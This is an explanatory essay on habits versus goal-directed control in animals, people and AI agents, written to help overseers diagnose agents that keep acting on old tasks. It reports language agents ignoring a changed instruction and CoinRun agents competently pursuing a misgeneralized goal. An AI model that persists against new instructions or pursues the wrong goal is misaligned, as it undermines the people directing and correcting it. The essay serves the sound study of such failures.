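# When goal-directed learners hand control to habits, and what that means for oversight

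## Habits, goals and what an overseer needs to find out

Psychologists call an action goal-directed when the agent chooses it for an outcome that it expects and currently wants. They call it a habit when a familiar situation triggers it, regardless of what the outcome is now worth. The distinction comes from experiments on rats and later on people, and researchers now also apply it to artificial agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act. The distinction matters for oversight (the ways people check, correct and stop an AI system during training and use) because people mostly steer an agent by giving it a new goal. A habit may continue after the goal changes, whereas a goal-directed action changes at once.

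In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on demonstrations of household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house. Each demonstration began by restating the task. The researchers then took a moment from a recorded episode when the agent was at a drawer, holding a cellphone, and changed only the task in the prompt, to putting two cellphones in the safe. The model wrote out the new task correctly but then put the phone in the drawer, which was the recorded action for the old task. The researchers replayed the environment and confirmed that going to the safe, opening it and placing the phone inside would have worked.

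Task replacement means giving an agent a new task in an otherwise unchanged situation. Liu and colleagues applied it to many recorded states and measured action persistence, the share of responses that repeat the old action after the new task has made it unsuitable. In most of their settings, persistence rose as training went on, so practice made the models less responsive to a change of task. An overseer who sees this persistence may well be right to suspect a habit, but an agent can also repeat an old action because it lacks the skill for the new one, has misunderstood something, or is competently pursuing some other goal.

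### What makes an action goal-directed

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for goal-directed action. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the agent must want that outcome when it acts. A rat's lever pressing is not goal-directed if the rat no longer wants the food, or if it is hungry but has never connected the lever with food. Experimenters can test for desire by making the food worthless after training (outcome devaluation), and for knowledge by delivering the food equally often whether or not the rat presses. Goal-directed pressing declines in both cases.

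An artificial agent has a "desire" in this sense if the current value of an outcome controls its choice, whether or not it feels anything. For a language-model agent, the instruction usually sets that value. For example, once the task names the safe, a phone in the drawer has no value.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward which actions to take, supplies mechanisms for both goal-directed and habitual action. In model-based control, the agent uses a learned model of its environment to work out the consequences of its actions before choosing. In model-free control, it skips this step and relies on stored action values or tendencies. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action has been, and it changes only through new experience. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, explain why such a value cannot respond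 to a sudden change in the outcome. The learner builds the value by adding up past rewards, without recording what they were or how much it wanted them at the time. Dolan and Dayan treat the two forms of control as ends of a spectrum, and many people in their studies showed a mixture of both.

### A lever that stops being worth pressing

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food worth 1, and the best alternative, say exploring the cage, is worth 0.5. The experimenter then makes the food worthless by pairing it with illness. A planner knows that the lever delivers food and that food is now worth 0, so it recomputes the lever's value as 0 and doesn't press again.

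A model-free learner has only the cached value, V = 1. After each press it applies the update

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, fixes how far one experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.1 and r = 0, every press leaves nine tenths of the previous value. V stands at 0.53 after six presses and at 0.48 after seven, so the learner needs seven unrewarded presses before the alternative has the higher value. With a learning rate of 0.01 it needs 69.

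Actions early in a sequence adjust even more slowly. As Dolan and Dayan describe, the learner uses its prediction at the next step in place of the reward still to come. If the rat must pull a chain to reach the lever, the chain's value cannot begin to fall until the lever's value has fallen. By the same arithmetic, and with no discount for delay, the chain's value takes seventeen rounds to drop below one half.

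Many AI agents do not learn from use, because their weights, the internal numbers that training sets, stay fixed once training ends. Their learning rate is then effectively 0, so a tendency stored in the weights does not fade however often the action fails. Only the agent's current input can change what it does next.

Some researchers object to equating habit with model-free control, as the lever example appears to do. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that in both, people respond on the basis of past rewards instead of current goals. But *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that reward drives model-free learning entirely, whereas a habit should not depend on outcomes. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* supports this distinction with evidence that human choices were best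 explained by habits that grow through repetition alone. On that view, each unrewarded press lowers the cached value but also strengthens the habit, because it is one more repetition.

The repetition view seems to fit the cellphone agent better. The agent was trained to copy recorded actions, with no reward for the outcome. A habit can form this way without any cached value.

### Three things people call the objective

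The word "objective" can mean the reward used in training, what the designers intended, or the goal stated in the current instruction. A habit can fit one of these but not another.

The designers of an imaginary shopping agent want customers to receive the product they asked for, but the training procedure gives the agent a reward of 1 for every completed purchase. Today's customer tells the agent to compare prices and buy nothing. If the agent has formed a habit of clicking "buy" whenever size and colour are filled in, it will violate that instruction. It will also go against the designers' intention whenever the selected product is the wrong one. The training score won't reveal either problem, because the habit matches the training reward perfectly. If the company later starts rewarding customer satisfaction instead, the habit will no longer match the reward either, and it will persist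 until enough retraining has weakened it.

In imitation learning, matching recorded actions takes the place of an explicit reward. Liu and colleagues observe that a model can predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the customer's requirements or by continuing a familiar sequence of option selections. Both methods fit the demonstration. In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how training pairs situations with goals. If each situation appears under only one goal, an agent can do well by linking an action to the situation and ignoring the goal. So when an agent that takes instructions acts out of habit, the objective it is most likely to miss is the current instruction, and ordinary training gives little warning of this.

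The top-level objective is what the agent as a whole is meant to achieve, as set by its designers or by the current instruction. These two sources can conflict, as when a user asks for something the designers have ruled out. An overseer must therefore decide which one the agent should have followed before counting an unchanged action as a failure. An agent that keeps refusing a forbidden request, for example, may be doing what its designers wanted.

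### Habit, incapacity, misunderstanding or another goal

When an agent fails, incapacity is the easiest explanation to overlook. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) make the same distinction between an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. A habit is a disposition, so before diagnosing one, an overseer has to show that the agent could have done otherwise.

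Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared that with what it did:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its skills − random score)

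In one of the researchers' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower after taking noisy measurements of the blocks. If random choice gives a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, the model scores 0.5 for goal-directedness when it builds a 16 cm tower. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has. The researchers queried the models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. The models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much less accurately when it was one step in a larger task.

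This rules out incapacity, provided the separate tests capture the skills the task needs. It does not establish habit, since a model that stops measuring too early also scores below 1. Everitt and colleagues concede a related weakness in one of their secondary measures, the number of measurements a model takes. A language model can get stuck repeating its own output, so a high count can come from either repetition or deliberate effort. If the shortfall does come from a missing skill, the remedy is to train that skill or stop assigning the task.

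An agent can misunderstand its instruction or the world. If it has misread its instruction, it needs a clearer one. The cellphone agent restated its instruction correctly, which is evidence against a misreading, but not decisive evidence, because a model can copy a sentence without the sentence influencing its next action. An agent that misunderstands the world does not know what its action will do, and so fails the knowledge condition. From outside, this can look identical to a habit. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Researchers still disagree about whether such people have unusually strong habits or unusually weak goal-directed control.

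Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to distinguish the two in a machine. An experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, test each copy's knowledge of its actions, and then silence the pathway that links the cue to the response. If habit is the cause, only the long-trained copy should keep responding, its knowledge should be intact, and silencing the pathway should restore its sensitivity to the outcome. The silencing step requires an agent with distinguishable planning and habit components, which many neural networks lack.

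Guo and colleagues provide evidence on whether an agent knows what its actions will do. They built 812 pairs of household goals that shared a situation but called for different actions. An agent trained on demonstrations chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that was right for the other goal. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict what an action would do before the agent carried it out. When the wording of the action gave no clue, the probe was right more than 97% of the time, even on the underlying model before any household training. On the same network with random weights, it was right 65% to 68% of the time. The network therefore contained information about consequences, but the agent mostly did not choose by it, and the probe cannot show whether the agent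 was able to. Even so, this pattern points to habit much more than to ignorance, and more facts about the environment would probably not fix it. Guo and colleagues instead trained the agent on the same situation under several goals.

An agent may also be competently pursuing a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. The reward had matched the designers' intentions throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, so the formal definition in *The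 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires that the agent still be capable there. An overseer can check for this by scoring the same behaviour against the suspected goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for a simulated mouse that was meant to find cheese, awarding a point for reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. The policies that missed the cheese were still capable of pursuing the corner.

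Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent uses all its skills to pursue the wrong goal. Their remedy was to vary the training, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it.

The CoinRun agents may have had a habit rather than a goal, despite the name "goal misgeneralisation". Langosco and colleagues' definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through the game: it is maximising some reward, or it is following an arbitrary fixed policy. A practised habit of running right can produce the same path as a goal of reaching the right-hand end, so it can pass as goal-directed. An experimenter could distinguish the two by blocking the usual route and leaving a detour that starts to the left. An agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level should take the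 detour if it can find it, whereas an agent with a habit of running right would stay at the barrier.

The same doubt applies to the cellphone case. The prompt still contained the history of the old episode, so the model may have inferred the old goal from it and pursued that. Habit seems the more likely explanation, because persistence grew with practice. Permanently closing the drawer and watching what the agent does next would help to distinguish the two.

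### The order of an overseer's work

An overseer can't check every situation an agent will meet, so they start by predicting where habits are likely. Situations of a kind the agent has long practiced under one goal are an obvious place to look. Theories of arbitration, the process that decides whether planning or habit controls the next action, give more specific guidance. The overseer then tests the agent in those situations by changing the goal and holding everything else fixed, and separately checks that the agent has the skills the new goal requires.

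If the old action persists, the next step is to look inside the agent, because an overseer often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the cause is a habit, missing knowledge or a rival goal. The inspection should cover any options (learned subroutines with their own rules for starting and stopping), because an option may run to its end without the agent checking its goal.

Before trying to repair a habit, an overseer has to decide whether it should be changed. Most overseers would want to keep an agent's habit of asking for confirmation, regardless of its instructions, before it deletes files, but not a habit of deleting them without asking. Intervention comes last because retraining can remove a useful habit along with a harmful one, and it is wasted effort if the problem was an ambiguous instruction.

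## Predicting when planning gives way to habit

Theories of arbitration explain why an agent that can plan sometimes acts from habit instead. Planning copes better with change, but it takes time and effort, so most of the theories hold that it is worth doing only where it improves the choice. They disagree about which quantities determine when the agent switches, and therefore about where habits will form. Researchers devised these theories to explain rats and people, so an overseer has to check whether each prediction relies on something an artificial agent lacks.

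### Following the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain runs a planner and a cache in parallel. Each produces a value for every action, together with a measure of how far that value might be wrong. The less uncertain value is the one that counts:

Q(s, a) = Q_tree(s, a) if σ²_tree < σ²_cache, and Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

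Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and σ² is the variance of the estimate. "Tree" stands for the planner, which searches a branching tree of possible futures. The variance measures uncertainty about the value, not randomness in the outcomes. An agent that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time is certain of its estimate, 0.5, even though it can't predict the result of the next press.

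Both systems start out ignorant but learn at different speeds. The planner learns which situation follows each action, so one new fact about the food changes its estimate of every action that leads to it. The cache's estimates for earlier actions change slowly in response to such a fact, as with the rat's chain and lever. The planner's estimates are therefore less uncertain early in training.

The planner also makes errors that practice cannot remove. In a shorter statement of the theory, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, Daw and colleagues note that planning time grows exponentially with depth. With four options at each step, looking two steps ahead means evaluating 16 sequences, and looking six steps ahead means evaluating 4,096. A brain cannot search them all, so the planner skips some branches. The theory represents the resulting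 errors as noise that accumulates with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value requires no search, so it adds no such noise.

Ignorance shrinks in both systems with practice, but it never reaches zero, because both give experience less weight as it ages in case the world has changed. Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. After long training, devaluing the food still reduced the rat's visits to the tray, which were one step from the food, but not its lever presses, which were two steps away. The extra step of search added enough noise to make the cache the less uncertain system for lever presses. When the researchers added a second action that earned a different food, the simulated rat had to spread its experience over more situations. The cache never had enough recent data about any one of them, so even the lever presses stayed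 goal-directed.

Daw and colleagues designed the theory to explain this same pattern in real rats, so the match is less impressive than a successful prediction. They also concede that the evidence on distance from the reward is weaker than the rest. In the experiment they rely on, the difference was significant only when data from normal rats were combined with data from two groups with brain lesions.

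A complicated task can thus favour either planning or habit. Many alternatives with little practice at each favour planning, whereas a long chain of steps before the reward favours habit. Daw and colleagues also make several predictions they had not tested. Mentally demanding tasks should discourage planning. Unexpected changes should encourage it, because they leave little relevant data and the planner uses limited data better than the cache does. The cache should do relatively well when one situation can lead at random to any of several others.

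On this theory, an overseer would look for habits first in the early steps of long, stable routines. For example, if a coding agent began every repair by reinstalling the software, twenty steps before any test passed or failed, the overseer would have reason to suspect a habit. The cellphone agent that Liu and colleagues studied fits the theory less well. Putting the phone in the drawer came at or near the end of its old task, where the theory predicts that planning lasts longest. But that agent learned by imitation, so the rule about distance from reward may not apply to it.

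### Planning only when it might change the choice

In Daw and colleagues' theory, the planner has to finish its search before the brain can compare the two uncertainties, so acting from habit saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that practised behaviour does get faster. Rats learning a maze pause at the junctions and look from one path to the other, but do this much less after long training. People also respond faster with practice, and extra options slow beginners but not well-trained people.

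In Keramati and colleagues' theory, arbitration uses only the cache, which holds a range of possible values for each action. The agent plans if learning an action's true value would be worth more, on average, than the reward it could have earned in the time. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, write the rule out in full. Call the action with the highest cached value a₁ and the runner-up a₂. The gain from learning that action a is really worth x is

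G(a, x) = Q(a₂) − x, if a is a₁ and x < Q(a₂)

G(a, x) = x − Q(a₁), if a is not a₁ and x > Q(a₁)

G(a, x) = 0, otherwise

Information is therefore worth something only if it shows that the favourite is worse than the runner-up, or that another action is better than the favourite. The value of perfect information, VPI(a), is the average of G over all the values x might have. The agent plans if

VPI(a) > R̄τ

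where R̄ is the average reward it earns per unit of time and τ is the time planning takes.

Suppose action 1 has a cached mean of 5 and action 2 a cached mean of 4. The agent earns 2 units of reward a second, and planning takes a tenth of a second, so planning costs 0.2. Learning action 2's true value helps only if that value is above 5, since otherwise the agent picks action 1 anyway. If the possible values of action 2 follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is

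VPI = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = (5 − 4)/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. Early in training, with σ = 2, z is 0.5 and the gain is 2 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.40. That is twice the cost, so the agent plans. After long practice, with σ = 0.2, z is 5 and the gain is about 0.00000001, so the agent relies on its cached values. The changeover comes at a standard deviation of about 1.4.

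If both actions had a cached mean of 5, the agent would not switch to habit until the standard deviation fell to 0.5, because even a small correction can break a tie. An agent with two equally good actions should therefore keep planning through much more practice than an agent with one good action and one poor one. If the agent in the original example began to earn 4 units a second, it would give up 0.4 units by taking the time to plan, slightly more than planning is worth even at σ = 2. It would then stop planning, although nothing about the two actions had changed.

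Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat and devalued its food after either 40 or 240 rewarded trials. After 40 trials, the rat was still planning, and its lever pressing dropped at once. In the 240-trial run, it had stopped planning after about 100 trials, and devaluation had no immediate effect. But as the test went on without food, the rat's average reward fell and the cached values of its two actions drew closer together. Planning eventually became worthwhile again, and the rat adjusted its lever pressing. An agent with fixed weights could not recover in this way.

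The theory's most important feature for an overseer is that a spoken or written instruction cannot affect arbitration, which uses only the cache. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. If someone tells the agent that the goal has changed, the cached values and their spread stay the same, so the agent still decides not to plan. An agent built this way would ignore a new instruction in the situations it had practised most, even if it understood the instruction perfectly.

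Keramati and colleagues propose an experiment to test this feature. A rat first learns, with moderate training, to find food in one arm of a maze. The experimenter then places it directly in that arm several times, with the food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the planner less certain without changing the cached values for the earlier turns. Keramati and colleagues predict that the rat will plan as much as before, whereas Daw and colleagues' rule implies that it will rely more on the cached values.

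### Reliability, effort and stakes

Tracking a full range of values for every action is itself laborious. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, reported evidence that people allocate control by a simpler measure, how reliable each system's predictions have been. The model-free system is unreliable if rewards keep differing from what it predicted, and the model-based system is unreliable if actions keep leading to unexpected situations. The researchers scanned people's brains while varying how predictable an action's results were, and found that a region on each side of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems.

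*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment. Its 24 participants made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens, and the cash value of each colour changed on every trial, so the best goal kept changing. In some blocks a choice led to its usual result 90% of the time, and in others the odds were even. The second choice offered either two options or four. People generally planned more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected extra options to overwhelm planning. Participants fell back on model-free control only when the task was both complex and unpredictable.

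This is consistent with Daw and colleagues' prediction that unexpected changes favour planning. A change in the task makes cached values out of date, while random results make plans unreliable. An overseer should worry more about habits where an agent's actions have erratic results than where the rules of the task occasionally change.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman treat effort as the main drawback of planning. Their 2018 chapter, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes an experiment in which people showed virtually no model-based control when they had to hold two numbers in memory while making choices. Disrupting a part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also made people rely more on habit. Kool and colleagues conclude that people plan when the extra reward is enough to offset the effort.

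Testing this requires a task in which planning earns more reward, which the standard "two-step" task does not provide. In that task, a first choice leads to one of two situations 70% of the time and to the other 30%, and a second choice may earn a reward. Neither simulated agents nor people earned more by planning more. Kool and colleagues therefore designed a new task with two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the reward on each planet drifts slowly. If the red planet has just given a large reward, a planner will take the red-bound ship from whichever pair comes next. A model-free learner has raised only the value of the ship it flew, so the reward doesn't help it choose when the other pair appears.

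Kool and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, found that people planned more when planning made their choices more accurate, and that higher rewards for accuracy strengthened this effect. When planning and model-free control were equally accurate, higher rewards did not change how much people planned.

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used the spaceship task to test whether people learn from the environment itself when planning is useful. For 125 trials, about half of their 140 participants saw the same pair of ships as on the previous trial 80% of the time, so it was usually enough to repeat a choice that had been rewarded. For the others, the pair changed 80% of the time, which made it more useful to apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. Both groups saw each pair equally often, and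 nobody told them about the pattern. Both groups then did another 125 trials with an even mix of repeats and changes.

Held and colleagues fitted a model to those later trials, with a weight ranging from 0 (purely model-free choice) to 1 (pure planning). The weight averaged 0.79 in the group used to alternation and 0.67 in the group used to repetition. A direct analysis of how participants responded to reward showed no such difference, so the result depends on the fitted model and I would not rely on it heavily.

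The group that was used to repetition also tended to pick the same ship again whether or not it had brought a reward, which suggests that repetition has an effect of its own. The groups practiced the same amount but in a different order. An overseer who looks only at how often an agent met each situation in training would miss such a difference.

The theories disagree about how higher rewards affect planning. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, multiplying every reward by five also multiplies the value of information and the cost of time by five, so the agent plans exactly as much as before. A single important decision among ordinary ones raises the benefit of planning but barely changes the average reward, so the agent plans more. A generally richer environment raises only the cost of time, which favours habit. Boedecker and colleagues used a version of this rule to explain why people sometimes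 do worse on complex problems when promised a large reward.

Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, condense the trade-off into a rough formula:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much better the best action is than an action picked at random. If all the available actions lead to much the same result, a habit will do as well as a plan.

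### Habits that store no values

The theories so far treat habits as a product of past reward, but Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig hold that habits grow through repetition alone. They tested the idea on a simulated brain, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the view to William James in 1890. If habits store no values, they may not require reinforcement learning.

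As an illustration, let a habit's strength H move a tenth of the way towards 1 each time the agent takes the action:

H ← H + 0.1(1 − H)

Starting from 0, H passes 0.9 after 22 repetitions, whether or not any of them earned a reward. Seven unrewarded presses are enough to make the model-free rat give up the lever, but they would raise H from 0.90 to 0.95.

Some experiments on people support the repetition view. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* varied how often participants made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits at test, and these habits had little to do with value-based measures of habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* found that as people repeated their actions, a bias towards repeating them reduced the influence of their goals.

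In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra practice made responses feel more automatic but did not make people more likely to respond out of habit. The authors suggest that a measurable effect may take weeks or months of repetition. That would be a problem for any theory in which practice produces habits, including those based on cached values.

Under the repetition view, an overseer can simply count how often the agent took each action in each kind of situation during training, without working out what reward the action earned. This is especially useful for an agent trained by imitation, where there may be no rewards to examine.

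### A preference for simple policies

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, derive both planning and habit from a single aim, which is to earn reward while keeping behaviour easy to describe. They gave an agent two neural networks of the same size and connected them to the same inputs. One produces a default policy, π₀, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The other produces the policy that actually controls the agent, π. Training maximises

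E_π[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

The first term is the expected reward. L(π₀) is the amount of information needed to describe the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the amount needed to describe how the controlling policy differs from it. The weight λ sets how much simplicity matters. To keep the default simple, the researchers added noise to its connections, which limits how much information they can carry.

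In a navigation task, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one of them was the goal more often than the other. The intact agent followed the cue, but when the researchers disabled the controlling network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. The researchers hadn't programmed this habit into the default network. It learned to ignore the cue because doing so made the network simpler and the more frequent goal was right most of the time.

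The same agent reproduced an effect of long practice. The researchers trained it to act for reward, then delivered the reward whether or not it acted. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept responding. This happened because the default policy had gradually come to copy the rewarded action, and the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the default. Disabling the default network weakened the effect.

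Suppose an agent subject to that penalty chooses between two actions, and a new goal makes the unfamiliar one worth g more than the familiar one. If the default stays fixed, the best policy under this objective multiplies the default's odds of choosing the unfamiliar action by e^(g/λ). With g = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the odds rise 7.4 times. If the default chooses the unfamiliar action half the time, the agent will choose it 88% of the time. If long practice has reduced the default's probability to 10%, the agent will choose it only 45% of the time for the same g. Raising g to 0.5 brings that up to 94%. A strong default therefore interferes mostly with new goals of minor importance, and an overseer who tests only with large changes of goal could miss the effect.

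Of the theories, this one applies most directly to artificial agents because its evidence comes from trained networks. But Moskovitz and colleagues built in a separate default network and an explicit reward for simplicity, and a network without them might not divide its work in the same way. They also found that the pressure towards simplicity helped their agent learn new goals faster in a familiar setting, so removing it to prevent habits could slow that learning.

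### Where the predictions differ

Keramati and colleagues compare their theory with two others, one by Daw and colleagues and an older one by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In Dickinson's theory, an animal stays goal-directed only while it experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how fast rewards arrive. The table gives each theory's prediction for behaviour after long training.

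| Actions available | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions with the same outcome | Habit | Habit or planning | Planning |
| Two actions with different outcomes of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two actions with different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

Experiments supported the predictions in the first and third rows, where all three accounts agree. Nobody had tested the predictions in the other two rows when Keramati and colleagues wrote. The last row matters most to an overseer, because in many practical tasks one course of action is clearly better than the rest. The repetition view also predicts a habit in that row, since an agent that has learned which action is better will rarely take the other.

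Reward schedules further distinguish the accounts. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, while an interval schedule rewards the first response after a set time. Suppose a rat doubles its pressing from 30 to 60 presses a minute. If every tenth press produces a reward, its rewards double from 3 to 6 a minute. If a press produces a reward only once 30 seconds have passed since the last reward, its rewards rise only from about 1.94 to 1.97 a minute.

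Early in training on a ratio schedule, as a rat presses faster, it also earns rewards faster, so Dickinson's account predicts goal-directed pressing. Later, the pressing rate settles, the reward rate becomes constant too, and habit takes over. Keramati and colleagues discuss this ratio case. The same reasoning extends to interval schedules, where the two rates are only weakly correlated from the start, so habits should form sooner.

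Judging by their rules, the other theories don't make the same prediction. If habits come from repetition, a ratio schedule should produce stronger ones in the same amount of time, because it encourages faster pressing. Keramati and colleagues' rule also favours habit on a ratio schedule if the schedule gives more reward per minute, since time spent planning then means more reward missed. Daw and colleagues' rule makes no clear prediction, because it depends on how each schedule affects the two uncertainties. An experimenter could separate Dickinson's account from the repetition view by giving two groups equal numbers of presses and rewards on different schedules, since only Dickinson's account would still predict a difference.

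If an AI monitoring agent earned a reward for each fault it found, and faults occurred about once an hour, checking every minute would earn it hardly more than checking every two minutes. Dickinson's account would then predict habitual checking, even though the agent was rewarded only for finding faults.

### Conditions that favour habit

An overseer of an agent with fixed weights should look for these conditions in its training, since that is when its habits formed. Some of them have support from trained networks as well as from animals or people:

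- The agent has practised the action for a long time. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent became slower to adjust with more training, and action persistence rose with training in most of the settings Liu and colleagues examined.
- One goal has been much more common than others in the same situation. Moskovitz and colleagues' default network learned to ignore the goal cue under this condition.
- Training rewards simple behaviour or penalises departures from a default policy. The evidence comes from an agent whose designers built in both pressures.

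Only argument supports extending the remaining conditions to artificial agents. Daw's and Keramati's simulated rats follow the theories because researchers programmed them to, so they do not show that a trained network would do the same.

- One action is clearly better than the alternatives. This prediction was untested even in animals when Keramati and colleagues made it, and Daw and colleagues' theory disagrees.
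- Many steps separate the action from its reward.
- Actions have unpredictable results and there are many options to consider.
- Time or computation is scarce. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a tight limit on how much it can write before acting.
- The decision matters little compared with what the agent usually earns, or planning would not improve it.
- The same situation comes up many times in a row instead of alternating with others.
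- The agent's earnings barely depend on how often it acts. This follows from Dickinson's account, and the repetition view gives no reason to expect it.

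## Testing for habit by making the outcome worthless

Knowing which conditions favour habit helps an overseer decide where to look, but it can't settle whether a particular action is a habit. The standard test is to devalue the outcome and see whether the action continues. Psychologists developed this test for rats, and it has mostly worked well with them. The results in people have been confusing, and several of the reasons would apply to any similar test on a machine.

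### The procedure

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test where the lever produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and this knowledge affected how much they pressed.

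Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the design in more detail in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The design has five steps, each of which rules out a different mistake.

1. **Train the action.** The rats earned either sugar or grain pellets by pressing and received the other kind free. Both groups therefore knew both foods, and only one food depended on the lever.
2. **Devalue the outcome away from the action.** The experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods. If the rats had pressed and then received the spoiled food, the cached value of pressing would have fallen with each bad experience. A drop in pressing would then have been no evidence of goal-directed control.
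3. **Confirm that the subject no longer wants the outcome.** The experimenters continued until the rats refused the pellets when offered them freely. A rat that presses because it still likes the food is goal-directed, but without this check it would look habitual.
4. **Test in extinction, which means delivering no outcome at all.** The rat cannot discover during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so any difference must come from what it learned earlier.
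5. **Compare with a control group that has lost its desire for something else.** Illness might make any rat sluggish, and pressing declines in any rat once the food stops. Both groups share these effects, so they cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn food again afterwards and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. If the control group's aversion had been weaker, those rats might have pressed more for that reason alone.

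Researchers who reward people with tokens need another way to carry out the third step. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues told participants that their container for one colour of coin was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. Participants then had four seconds to collect coins from a display of both colours. Anyone who collected the worthless coins either still wanted them or had misunderstood.

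### Brief and extended training in rodents

According to Perez and Dickinson, earlier attempts to show goal-directed lever pressing by devaluation had all failed. Those experiments used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press had the same chance of producing food.

In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues tested whether the schedule was responsible. They first matched rats on the two schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food, and devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Matching the rate of reward instead gave the same result. The ratio-trained rats stayed goal-directed even though they pressed more often in a given time.

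This difference is hard to explain if habits grow through repetition alone. Perez and Dickinson acknowledge that Miller and colleagues' repetition model can reproduce it, but object that the model needs arbitrary assumptions. Dickinson's account, in which goal-directed control depends on an experienced correlation between responding and reward, explains the result more directly, though he proposed it after seeing these data.

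Adams was the first to report the effect of long practice, in 1982. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes how rats that had not practised far beyond learning the task pressed less once the food made them ill, while rats that had practised long past that point kept working for it. Several laboratories have since replicated this, but Jonkman and colleagues found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule.

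The details of training seem to matter at least as much as its length. DeRusso and colleagues gave mice extended training on interval schedules. The mice developed habits when food became available at random times, but not when it became available after a fixed time. Perez and Dickinson point out that on a fixed interval, animals press more slowly after each reward and faster as the next one approaches. Their pressing therefore continues to vary with their rewards.

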